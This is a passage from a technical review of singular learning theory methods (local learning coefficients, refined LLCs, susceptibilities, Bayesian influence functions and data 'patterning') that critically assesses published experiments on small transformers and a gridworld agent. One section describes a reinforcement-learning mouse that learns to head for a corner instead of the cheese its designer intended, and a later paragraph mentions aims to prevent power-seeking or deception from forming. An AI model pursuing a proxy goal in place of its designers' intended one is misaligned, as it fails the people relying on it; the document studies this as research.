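Cullen and colleagues say that the LLC ranks solutions and that the dynamics of optimization determine when a network moves between them. Lakkapragada tried to predict that timing with the Arrhenius equation, the law from chemistry that gave inconclusive results on the toy model of superposition. Under this equation, the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the difference in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. In those networks, the logarithm of the transition time fell as the free energy difference rose, but the points were widely scattered around the trend.

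Lakkapragada counts this downward slope as support, although the printed equation implies an upward slope when its temperature factor is positive. Because the expected sign is unclear, it is hard to say what result would have refuted the law. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok, some of which might have grokked with longer training. And since it uses LLCs measured before and after each transition, it fits the law to completed transitions and doesn't predict them in advance.

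Another, more basic problem with the law is that the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but it practically never converts to graphite because the barrier is so high. Lakkapragada leaves measuring barrier heights to future work.

The same paper measured how the LLC grows with the difficulty of a problem in three families of models:

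| Model | Expected LLC | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials of rising degree | about half the degree | too low, and lower still when inputs come from a narrower range |
| Two-layer linear networks of width 100 and rank r | 100r − 0.5r² | fitted curve with terms 87.3r − 0.43r² |
| Autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data of rank r | no exact value known | almost exactly linear in r |

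Lakkapragada explains the low estimates for polynomials by saying that different coefficients can give the same function when inputs are restricted to an interval. That is impossible, because two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points. A likelier cause is that high powers are tiny when inputs are small. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss, and the sampler's pull toward its starting point keeps that direction from adding much to the estimate. Above degree 499, the 500 training examples also can't determine all the coefficients. For the autoencoders, the narrowest layer widened with r, so the number of weights grew linearly too, which may explain the straight line.

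### From loss to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the highest possible expected return and the return the policy achieves. A reward doesn't come with a probability of the data, so the paper borrows a principle from control theory that gives an outcome with cost g a weight of e^(−g). This leads to a generalized posterior:

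posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Gₙ(w))

Here n is the number of episodes, and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those episodes, so the estimate reweights each one by how likely its actions are under the policy w. The researchers prove that the free energy is again n times the regret plus λ log n, with a remainder that grows more slowly than log n.

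The theorem requires that no episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. Deterministic environments meet this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. A game of dice usually violates it, because a lucky episode can earn more than the best expected return. The formula applies to a suboptimal plateau only if the variance of the estimated regret meets a further condition, which one would have to verify for each plateau.

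The experiments use a mouse in an 11×11 grid that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for arriving sooner. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a share 1 − α of the episodes and at a random position in the rest. A convolutional network learned the policy with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. With α = 0.6, typical runs went through three phases, for which the researchers estimated the LLC in 25 runs:

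| Phase | Policy | Mean estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability | 28 (6) |
| 2b | heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The researchers predicted from the theory that regret would fall in sudden steps and the LLC would rise at each step. Others had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, so the rise in the LLC is the more informative result. A drop in regret with a flat or falling LLC would have counted against the theory. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the most runs with both transitions, so the table doesn't show how common the pattern is.

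These phases also show why the trade-off might matter for alignment. If training had stopped at step 2,000 in the paper's example run, the mouse would have headed for the corner, although the designer presumably wanted it to find the cheese. Under the theory, the posterior can favor such a policy for a long time because it is simpler. With an LLC gap of 200, as between the last two phases, and an invented regret gap of 0.1, the posterior would favor the simpler policy until about 20,000 episodes.

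The estimator uses preconditioned SGLD with nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200, and generates new episodes from the current policy at every sampling step. Unlike ordinary losses, regret has a fixed maximum because rewards are bounded, so a policy with high regret leaves less room for the sampler to find worse ones. This alone could make the estimate rise whenever regret falls.

The paper has some evidence against this explanation. In 23 runs, the phase averages of the LLC and regret did not fall on a straight line (p = 0.0001), although this doesn't rule out a curved relationship. The LLC estimate also fell gradually during phase 3 while the policy hardly changed. The researchers repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the last two phases both have zero regret. The transition between them often still appeared as a spike or a change in slope,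 but these estimates were much noisier.

Some settings skipped phase 2b. The formula allows this when phase 3 becomes favored over phase 1 before phase 2b does. The researchers can compute the exact regret of any policy in this small grid, so they could combine it with the estimated LLCs to forecast which settings skip the phase.

For timing, the paper instead fits the number of steps between phases 1 and 2b to a formula with three adjustable coefficients:

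steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1h

The horizon h measures how far ahead the agent values rewards. The fit is close, with errors of at most 9.1%, but it uses neither regret nor the LLC and covers at most ten combinations of settings. The researchers argue that a shorter horizon and a larger α should both increase the incentive to leave phase 1, which in the theory would bring the transition forward. In the fitted formula, a shorter horizon does bring the transition forward, but a larger α delays it.

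## Tracing a change to particular weights and kinds of data

If one attention head becomes more complex while another becomes simpler, the LLC of the whole network may hardly change. Even when it does, it doesn't show which weights changed or what they learned. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced refined LLCs, which measure one component at a time on data the researcher chooses.

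Their four training runs of a small language model show why this helps. In every run, the estimates for heads that predict common token sequences began to fall once the network had learned such sequences, but in some runs the estimate for the whole network did not fall then. Hoogland and colleagues had found a fall in the whole-network estimate in all five of their own runs, so whether it appears may depend on the sampler settings as well as the random seed.

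### Restricting the weights, the data or both

To measure one component, split the checkpoint's weights into v\*, the component's own weights, and u\*, all the others. The sampler holds u\* fixed and draws only v, from a local posterior proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(u\*, v) − ½γ‖v − v\*‖²)

The weight-refined estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(u\*, v)] − Lₙ(u\*, v\*))

In practice, SGLD applies its gradient steps and noise only to the weights in v.

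The data-refined estimate lets all the weights vary but replaces Lₙ with L′ₙ, the loss on some other dataset, both in the posterior and in the average:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L′ₙ(w)] − L′ₙ(w\*))

Combining the two restrictions gives

λ̂ = nβ (E[L′ₙ(u\*, v)] − L′ₙ(u\*, v\*))

As an invented example, suppose a network has two weights, its loss on prose is w₁², its loss on code is w₂², and the training data contain equal amounts of each. The theoretical LLCs at the origin are:

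| Weights allowed to vary | All data | Prose only | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| w₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Only the combined restriction shows that w₁ serves prose and w₂ serves code.

Wang and colleagues interpret a rise in the estimate as the component's weights holding more information about patterns in the chosen data, and a fall as the weights holding less. They avoid calling these changes memorization and forgetting because neither term is precise here. A fall doesn't necessarily make the network worse, since the component may now use a simpler method or another component may now do the same work. The estimate can also rise just because the loss curves more sharply in the same directions, since at their settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 200) a direction needs a curvature of about 6.7 to contribute half its true value.

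Changing the data can also violate the theory's requirement that the checkpoint be a local minimum of the loss the estimator uses. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients from code and from all other text cancel, but neither has to be zero. The sampler can therefore reduce the loss on code while increasing it on other text, which lowers the estimate.

### Heads with different jobs develop differently

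Wang and colleagues applied these estimates to the two-layer language model from the work on stages, using the same training run on text from the Pile. Each of its 16 heads has about 33,000 weights, and together they hold about a sixth of the network's weights. Most of the rest are in the token embedding and the output layer, which the curves for single heads don't cover.

To find out what each head does, they replaced its output with its average over the data (mean ablation). From 100,000 samples of text, they took the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most and checked which patterns these tokens completed. They also looked at where each head attends. In the table, 0:7 means head 7 of layer 0, counting both from zero. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

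| Type | Heads | Behavior at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends almost entirely to the current token; its role is unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | complete sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 | predict multigrams |

The heads' weight-refined curves start out similar and then diverge. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups largely matched the head types. The match is clearest in layer 1, where all four clustering algorithms they tried separated the two induction heads from the rest. In layer 0, dividing the curves into two groups put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. Early in training, 0:0 attended mainly to spaces, which may explain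 its unusual curve.

With only eight curves per layer, the usual statistics for choosing the number of groups didn't work, so the researchers chose it by eye. Groups fitted to one training run assigned most heads correctly in three others, which is a better test of the grouping. But in one run the procedure misclassified a previous-token head as the current-token head, and in another it failed to separate the current-token head.

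Among the multigram heads, those with higher final estimates predicted a greater variety of multigrams. The count covers only patterns found among each head's 1,000 most affected tokens, so it may miss others the head has stored. The induction heads and the bracket-matching head had low estimates, which makes sense because a short rule describes what they do.

Two other measures give much of the same information about the finished network. One is a form of ablation that replaces a head's output with its output on a different input and measures how much the loss rises. It ranked the heads in almost the same order as their final LLC estimates, and it generally takes less compute than estimating the LLC. The other measure, the trace of the Hessian for each head, gave a similar order. Over training, the trace was noisier and separated the types less clearly, and on code it was inconclusive. Ablation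 was better at showing that 0:0 was unusual, while the LLC curves were better at distinguishing 0:5 and 1:6. The case for refined LLCs therefore rests more on their curves over training than on their final values.

### Choosing data that separates two similar heads

On ordinary training data, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 finished with nearly identical estimates. Wang and colleagues then repeated the estimates using the loss on code from GitHub. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected higher estimates for the induction heads and lower ones for heads that predict multigrams uncommon in code. The results matched these expectations, and the estimate for 1:6 ended well above that for 1:7.

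Head 1:6 seems to specialize in repeated patterns common in code. The examples most affected by ablating 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those most affected by ablating 1:7. The code curve for 1:6 also peaked several thousand steps later than the curve for 1:7. With one induction head ablated, the network became better at learning from context when the remaining head's curve peaked. These checks support the view that the heads do different things and form at different times, but only training without code could show whether code caused the difference.

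Wang and colleagues also estimated the whole network's LLC on children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts and several human languages. Most of these curves looked like the original shifted up or down, so data refinement without weight refinement revealed little. Because of these shifts, it is safer to compare two heads on one dataset than one head on two datasets. Researchers still have to guess which data will be informative, as code happened to be. Later methods address this by measuring each component's response to many kinds of data.

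### Head 0:7, from curve to circuit

Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer network as a reference, which can predict simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers. They then replaced the usual loss with a measure of how far the two-layer model's predictions diverged from the reference network's. A head's LLC under this loss should reflect how much of the head is used to predict simple multigrams.

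Early in training, these curves resembled the ordinary ones. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the estimates for the multigram heads in layer 0, including 0:7, began to fall, while those in layer 1 rose. This was surprising, because ablation indicated that the layer 0 heads were still mainly predicting multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to passing information to layer 1.

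The curves alone are weak evidence for this. As the two-layer model surpasses the reference network, its weights no longer minimize the divergence between the two, so the sampler can find weights that match the reference more closely. That would lower the estimates for all heads, though it wouldn't readily explain why the layers moved in opposite directions.

Ablating head 0:7 at two checkpoints gave more direct evidence. At step 8,500, the head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation", and comparisons such as "more … than". By step 50,000, those words were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablating it, and head 1:1 had taken over the comparisons. Of the tokens most affected at that point, 23.4% closed a bracket, a quotation or a similar pair, and manual inspection found others that the automatic procedure had missed. The corresponding figure for head 1:5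 was 98%. Head 1:5 mostly attends to the opening bracket, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely.

To test whether 1:5 depends on layer 0, they used path patching on artificial sentences with brackets. They ablated the multigram heads in layer 0, saved the resulting output of 1:5, and substituted it for 1:5's usual output in the intact network. Any increase in loss must therefore come from the missing input to 1:5 from those heads. For nested brackets, patching began to increase the loss at about the point in training that the curves had suggested. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

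The K-composition scores supported the same account. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the attention patterns of the layer 1 multigram heads increasingly depended on information written by those in layer 0. Wang and colleagues called this arrangement the multigram circuit. As far as they knew, it was the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

The evidence is stronger for the circuit than for the role of head 0:7, because the path patching removed all the layer 0 multigram heads together. In *38.2*, an AXRP podcast episode (Filan, 2024), Jesse Hoogland said that the researchers still didn't fully understand the model and were using ablations to verify the coordination. Refined LLCs gave them a reason to look for the circuit, and the interventions established that head 1:5 depends on layer 0.

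### Interactions that disappear when other weights are frozen

The LLCs of separate components need not add up to the LLC of the group. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², an increase in one weight can cancel a decrease in the other, so the joint LLC is 1/2. Each weight also has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is frozen, so the separate LLCs sum to 1. For the loss w₁²w₂² at the origin, the joint LLC is 1/2, but freezing either weight at zero makes the loss zero for every value of the other, so both separate LLCs are 0. A component can therefore look unimportant when its effect on the loss depends on changing other weights too.

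*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measured this effect in the language model Pythia-1B. The joint LLC estimate for its eight first-layer heads was only 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. But the heads substitute for each other, so removing all eight did far more damage than the eight separate removals combined. Estimating groups jointly would help, but the model's 144 heads and feedforward layers form 10,296 pairs, even before counting larger groups.

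Ji and colleagues also tested whether the refined LLC identifies the components that matter for a task. They found a circuit for completing brackets using interventions and no geometric measure. At the end of training, the LLC estimates and ablation ranked all 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

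They also tracked the Fisher trace over training. This measure of curvature determines the estimated LLC when the pull is strong enough. Changes in a component's trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating that component, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. Replacing the component's own ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Much of the match therefore came from a trend common to the whole model, so a component's curve is most informative about that component where it departs from the trend.

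### Curves that depend on the sampler

Sampler settings differ widely between studies. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps with a step size of 0.001 and a strong pull, γ = 200. Carroll and colleagues used the same nβ of 30 for their regression transformers, but a pull of only γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005. They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500. A pull that weak hides almost no directions, but the chains are too short to settle in directions where the curvature is much below 0.3. The two sets of estimates reflect different directions, so their values aren't comparable.

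If the pull is too weak, the samples may no longer describe the trained component. Ji and colleagues found that SGLD at standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the network's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended mainly on the pull and hardly on the loss.

Step size is another concern for the head curves. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, SGLD on a quadratic loss diverges in any direction with curvature above about 127, and they found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the whole network reached about 5,000 during training. Their chains didn't necessarily fail, because the directions within a single head may have much lower curvature and the loss isn't quadratic far from the checkpoint. But it is important to repeat the curves at other step sizes.

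Hitchcock and Hoogland compared curves for one head of a four-layer transformer at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves. RMSProp-SGLD, the preconditioned sampler that did well in their benchmark, gave more consistent curves and fewer spikes in the loss traces. Consistent curves can still be wrong, since a sampler can repeat the same error at every step size. Each curve took about 15 minutes on a TPU, so checking every head at several step sizes is practical in a model this small.

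## Measuring and steering how a network responds to its data

Susceptibilities reduce the guesswork in choosing data for a refined LLC. They measure how a component would respond to a small change in the training data, and one set of samples is enough to test thousands of possible changes. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetizes in an external field.

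### From a change in the data to a covariance

Suppose a small share h of the training data is replaced by code. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. Let φ(w) now stand for any quantity that depends on the weights, and let g(w) be the Gaussian factor that pulls the sampler toward the checkpoint. The average of φ over the local posterior is

E_h[φ] = ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) g dw / ∫ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) g dw

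At h = 0, differentiating the numerator contributes −nβE[φΔL] and differentiating the denominator contributes +nβE[φ]E[ΔL]. Together they give

dE_h[φ]/dh = −nβ (E[φΔL] − E[φ]E[ΔL]) = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

Baker and colleagues divide this rate by nβ and call the result, −Cov(φ, ΔL), the susceptibility. The covariance is taken over the original posterior, so researchers can estimate it without retraining or sampling again. They compute the loss on the new data at each sample they already have, then take the covariance.

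The measured response still depends on the sampler settings. If the loss is ½w² and the new data add hw, the minimum moves from 0 to −h. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the settings Baker and colleagues used, the posterior average of w moves only to −h/11, because the γ term pulls w toward 0.

To study one component, such as an attention head, they let φ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. Multiplying the average of this φ by nβ gives the weight-refined LLC estimate, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This is only loosely true, because φ still uses the original loss, whereas an LLC estimate on the new data would use the new loss. If the new data only make a quadratic loss steeper, and the pull is negligible, the LLC stays at 1/2 but the susceptibility is negative.

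The data change can be as small as extra weight on one token in one context, in which case ΔL is that token's loss minus the average loss. Once each head's average score is subtracted, a negative susceptibility means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. Baker and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

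### Recovering groups of heads

Baker and colleagues computed these scores for the 16 heads of the two-layer language model from the work on stages. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which include code, legal opinions and patents, and ran PCA on the scores in each layer.

The first component explains 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. It has about the same weight on every head and mainly separates tokens that start words from tokens that end them. The estimator may inflate this component because one of its terms multiplies a head's average rise in loss by the token's average excess loss when the whole network varies. The second factor is the same for all heads, so the term adds a common pattern to their scores.

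The second component explains only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separates the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from all the others. In the data, it contrasts repeated sequences with word endings. The same split appeared in three other training runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. The third component is harder to interpret, although its five positive heads include three that ablation had linked to closing brackets.

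These groups match the roles that earlier researchers had found by ablation. For individual tokens, however, susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in loss from zeroing a head's output. Baker and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities carry information that ablation doesn't, but the same result means that ablation can't confirm the individual scores.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows the same model through training. It plots each token in context as a point based on its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, using UMAP, a dimension-reduction method designed to keep neighboring points together. At step 9,000, repeated sequences were still mixed with other tokens, but by step 17,500 they had moved to one side of the plot. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among repeated tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

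This timing fits the rise in the prefix-matching score. The average susceptibility to repeated sequences and the K-composition scores both start to grow earlier, around step 2,000. Susceptibilities therefore revealed the circuit early, but no earlier than the K-composition scores, which were designed to detect it.

Unexpectedly, the plots also showed space tokens that follow other spaces splitting off from the rest. By the end of training, these tokens formed a fin ordered roughly by the number of preceding spaces. Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to count spaces, but they don't explain how. The fin may depend on the tokenizer, which turns many spaces into separate tokens. UMAP can also distort distances, though the overall layout was similar in all four training runs.

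### Clustering tokens by response

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, responded to 780,000 tokens in context. They removed the pattern common to all components, linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbors, and searched for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest.

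The researchers found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for formatting text. Others group different tokens with the same use, such as variable names after a multiplication sign. An AI model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their tokens.

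Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters through modes, which are patterns in how contexts determine the next token. They prove that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes, up to a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because computing the modes of real text would require the true probability of every token in every context, which nobody knows.

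They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, an established method that re-expresses a network's activations as a few active features from a large set. A cluster counted as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14M model.

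The matched features were rarely active on other clusters, so they are fairly specific. But there were about 98,000 features to choose from, and many clusters consist of a single token. A feature that detects only that token could match such a cluster. Interpreting the 51% match rate would also require the rate for simpler groupings, such as all occurrences of one token.

In a second comparison, Gordon and colleagues tested whether the shape of the loss matters by setting nβ to zero, so that the samples came from plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They found only 288 clusters, which were smaller and contained less varied tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The posterior therefore adds information beyond random noise. At their usual settings of nβ = 3 and γ = 300, though, a quadratic direction needs a curvature of 100 for the loss to match the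 pull toward the trained weights, so the added information probably comes mostly from very steep directions.

### Influence between individual examples

If φ is the loss on example j and the data change gives more weight to example i, the same formula measures the influence of i on j. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) define this influence as −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that extra weight on i should lower the loss on j.

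The classical influence function instead multiplies the gradients of the two losses by the inverse of the Hessian. At a degenerate minimum the Hessian has no inverse, so practitioners add a constant to its diagonal. Kreer and colleagues show that the corrected formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

They tested the method by retraining an image network with about 2 million parameters on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, then comparing the actual losses with those predicted from the influence scores. The Bayesian scores were about as accurate as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical method, and more accurate than two other methods, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

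In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations were between words and their translations or synonyms, such as "She" and the French "elle". The scores were not checked by retraining at this size. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) later used these influence scores to detect anomalies.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses the same kind of covariance to study how all the examples in a dataset relate to each other. Two examples are close if the same changes to the weights tend to raise the loss on both. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the kernel approaches a well-defined limit as the training set grows.

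Researchers can also choose φ to be the loss on a whole dataset. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* does this in all its experiments, so its susceptibilities describe how one kind of data affects performance on another, rather than how a particular component responds.

### Does influence change at stage boundaries?

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived a prediction from SLT. Suppose the posterior is divided between phases U and V, with shares p and 1 − p. The covariance between two examples' losses is then the average covariance within the phases plus

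p(1 − p) × (difference in i's average loss between U and V) × (difference in j's)

This extra term is largest when the phases have equal shares. If both losses differ by 2 between the phases, it equals 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.04 at p = 0.99. Influence should therefore peak at a transition, especially for examples where the phases disagree most, and it can also change sign.

To test this, they trained a two-layer linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. Such a network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made it harder to learn about sparrows. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

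Retraining supported these results. Removing one example throughout training changed the other losses in a similar pattern, and removing it for a short period did the most damage when its measured influence was highest. This is good evidence that an example's effect depends on when the network sees it.

This result is weaker evidence for the two-phase explanation. The sampler used γ = 5,000, which limits each weight to a standard deviation of about 0.014, so it probably never covered two phases at once. The pattern also appeared in the classical influence function with a corrected Hessian and in an exact formula based on how much of each distinction the network had learned. Ordinary learning dynamics can therefore change influence without a posterior divided between phases.

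Lee and colleagues also report sudden changes in language models for tokens such as brackets and repeated sequences, near known transitions. Comparing scores across training requires care, because each checkpoint has its own local posterior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses Bayesian influence to compare original and rewritten training responses. It evaluates both versions on the same samples from the same checkpoint, and doesn't treat absolute values from different checkpoints as comparable. A peak in influence over training could partly reflect a change in how widely the losses vary, so it would help to check whether the correlation also peaks.

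### Choosing data to produce an internal change

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each internal quantity and a column for each possible data change. Leaving out a factor of nβ, a small data change dh moves the internal quantities by

dμ = χ dh

To produce a chosen change dμ, they compute

dh = χ⁺ dμ

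where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. If several data changes would work, this picks the smallest.

Suppose, for example, that head A has a susceptibility of 2 to code and 0 to recipes, while head B has a susceptibility of 0 to code and 0.1 to recipes. Raising the quantity measured for head A by 1 takes 0.5 units of extra weight on code, but raising head B's by 1 takes 10 units of extra weight on recipes. When the response is weak, the data must change a lot, and the linear approximation is least reliable for large changes. If none of the available data affect a quantity, reweighting them cannot change it.

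Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the small language model. The second component of the susceptibilities linked this circuit to repeated sequences, so the calculation reduced to reweighting tokens by their score on that component. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each weight.

At weight 0, almost no induction heads formed. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained at weight 4 often had three, instead of the usual one or two. At weight 0, the intervention also changed responses to numbers, word parts and left brackets. Every reweighted model in the comparison had a higher loss on the original data than the unmodified model.

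This shows that the selected tokens help cause the circuit to form, but not that susceptibilities were needed to find them. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have selected repeated sequences with a simple rule. Wang and Murfet compared the reweighted models with normally trained ones, but not with models reweighted using such a rule.

They also tested the spacing fin by editing the data by hand. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the trained model no longer had a coherent fin. When they added long runs of closing braces, a similar fin appeared for brackets. So the plots depend on patterns in the training data, but this doesn't establish how the network processes those patterns.

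### Selecting between two algorithms

In the second main experiment, which was harder, small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. Its accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned.

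Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so under the free energy formula the posterior should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training examples affected networks that had learned each rule. They then found the examples whose susceptibilities differed most between the two rules, generated more like them, and trained 100 networks on each modified dataset. The "almost nested" examples are valid sequences followed by two extra closing parentheses. The "almost equal" examples have opening and closing counts that differ by two, and their running count is below zero at least as often as above it.

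| Training data | Estimated LLCs compared with the original data | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" examples | higher for the nesting rule, almost unchanged for the counting rule | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" examples | lower for both, especially the nesting rule | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned the counting rule with more "almost nested" examples, and a larger share learned nesting with more "almost equal" examples. Both shifts went in the predicted direction, even though the two rules give the same answer on every added example.

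The LLC prediction was only half right. The "almost equal" examples lowered both LLCs, although they should have raised that of the counting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the data change was too large for a linear approximation. This is plausible because they removed about two thirds of the incorrectly nested examples to make room. Another possible reason is that their susceptibilities keep the original loss in φ, while the LLC estimates used the loss on the modified data.

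The change in behavior also has a simpler explanation. An "almost nested" sequence has no error until the very end, so comparing the counts is an easy way to reject it. In an "almost equal" sequence, the counts are close but the running count drops below zero, which a network that checks nesting can detect. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can find examples that steer learning, but not that these examples work by changing the LLC. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing datasets that make the same rule easier but change its LLC by different amounts.

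Both main experiments use susceptibilities measured in finished networks to choose data for a new training run. The derivation covers only a small shift of the posterior around a trained network, so applying it to training from scratch also requires assuming that SGD tends to find what the posterior favors. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and consider their results additional evidence for it. They hope to adjust the data during training instead, and eventually to keep structures associated with power-seeking or deception from forming, but they have not yet tested either.

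### Larger models and their cost

| Measurement | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities of all attention heads | Pythia-1.4B | about $5,000 for one checkpoint |
| Clusters of tokens | Pythia-1.4B | 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days |
| Bayesian influence, example results | Pythia-2.8B | no total given |
| Patterning | 3 million parameters | about 500 times the cost of training |

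Whole-network LLCs have been estimated for larger models. Baker and colleagues cite *Compressibility Measures Complexity* for estimates on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Estimating susceptibilities takes more compute because each component needs its own samples. With m components, C samples for each and k probe datasets, the total compute is roughly mC(T + kF), where T is the compute for one training step and F is the compute for evaluating the losses on one dataset.

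Bayesian influence avoids that multiplication by m. Kreer and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC on 400 training sequences and 18 queries, and it was about 100 times faster for the largest models. EK-FAC becomes more competitive with many queries, because its slowest step is an initial calculation that all the queries share.

Patterning requires a lot of compute because it needs scores for a large part of the training data. The induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, compared with the equivalent of 15 million to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to improve in larger models and suggest training a second network to predict the scores.

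Interpreting the measurements may be a bigger obstacle than the compute they require. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M and fewer in every larger model they tried, including 249 in Pythia-1.4B, although larger models presumably learn more patterns. The original 510 clusters were still more cohesive than random groups of tokens under the larger models' susceptibilities, so the information hasn't disappeared. Sampling may be less accurate in larger models, or their responses may overlap too much for a method that assigns each token to at most one cluster.

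## Checking whether the estimates measure the theory's quantity

Stage boundaries, refined LLCs and susceptibilities all rely on samples from a local posterior, and researchers usually interpret them using theorems about the LLC. Experiments on transformers don't meet all the conditions of those theorems. Some of the unmet conditions probably matter little, but others change what the estimate means.

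### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC only makes sense at a local minimum. At a checkpoint from the middle of training, the loss still slopes, so many nearby weights have a lower loss, and their volume doesn't shrink as the tolerance goes to zero.

The estimator returns a number anyway. To see how a slope affects it, take the loss gw + ½aw², with the checkpoint at w = 0. The local posterior is still a bell curve, but its center moves downhill. Writing D for nβa + γ, the estimate becomes

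λ̂ = ½ · nβa/D − ((nβg)²/D) · (1 − nβa/(2D))

The first term is the usual contribution of a quadratic direction. The second is never negative when a ≥ 0, so a slope can only lower the estimate. The second term is largest in a flat direction, where it equals (nβg)²/γ.

With the two-layer language model's settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by at most 4.7. With a million examples, the original temperature and γ = 1, a gradient of only 0.001 could lower it by more than 5,000. So a low nβ and a high γ make the estimator usable in the middle of training.

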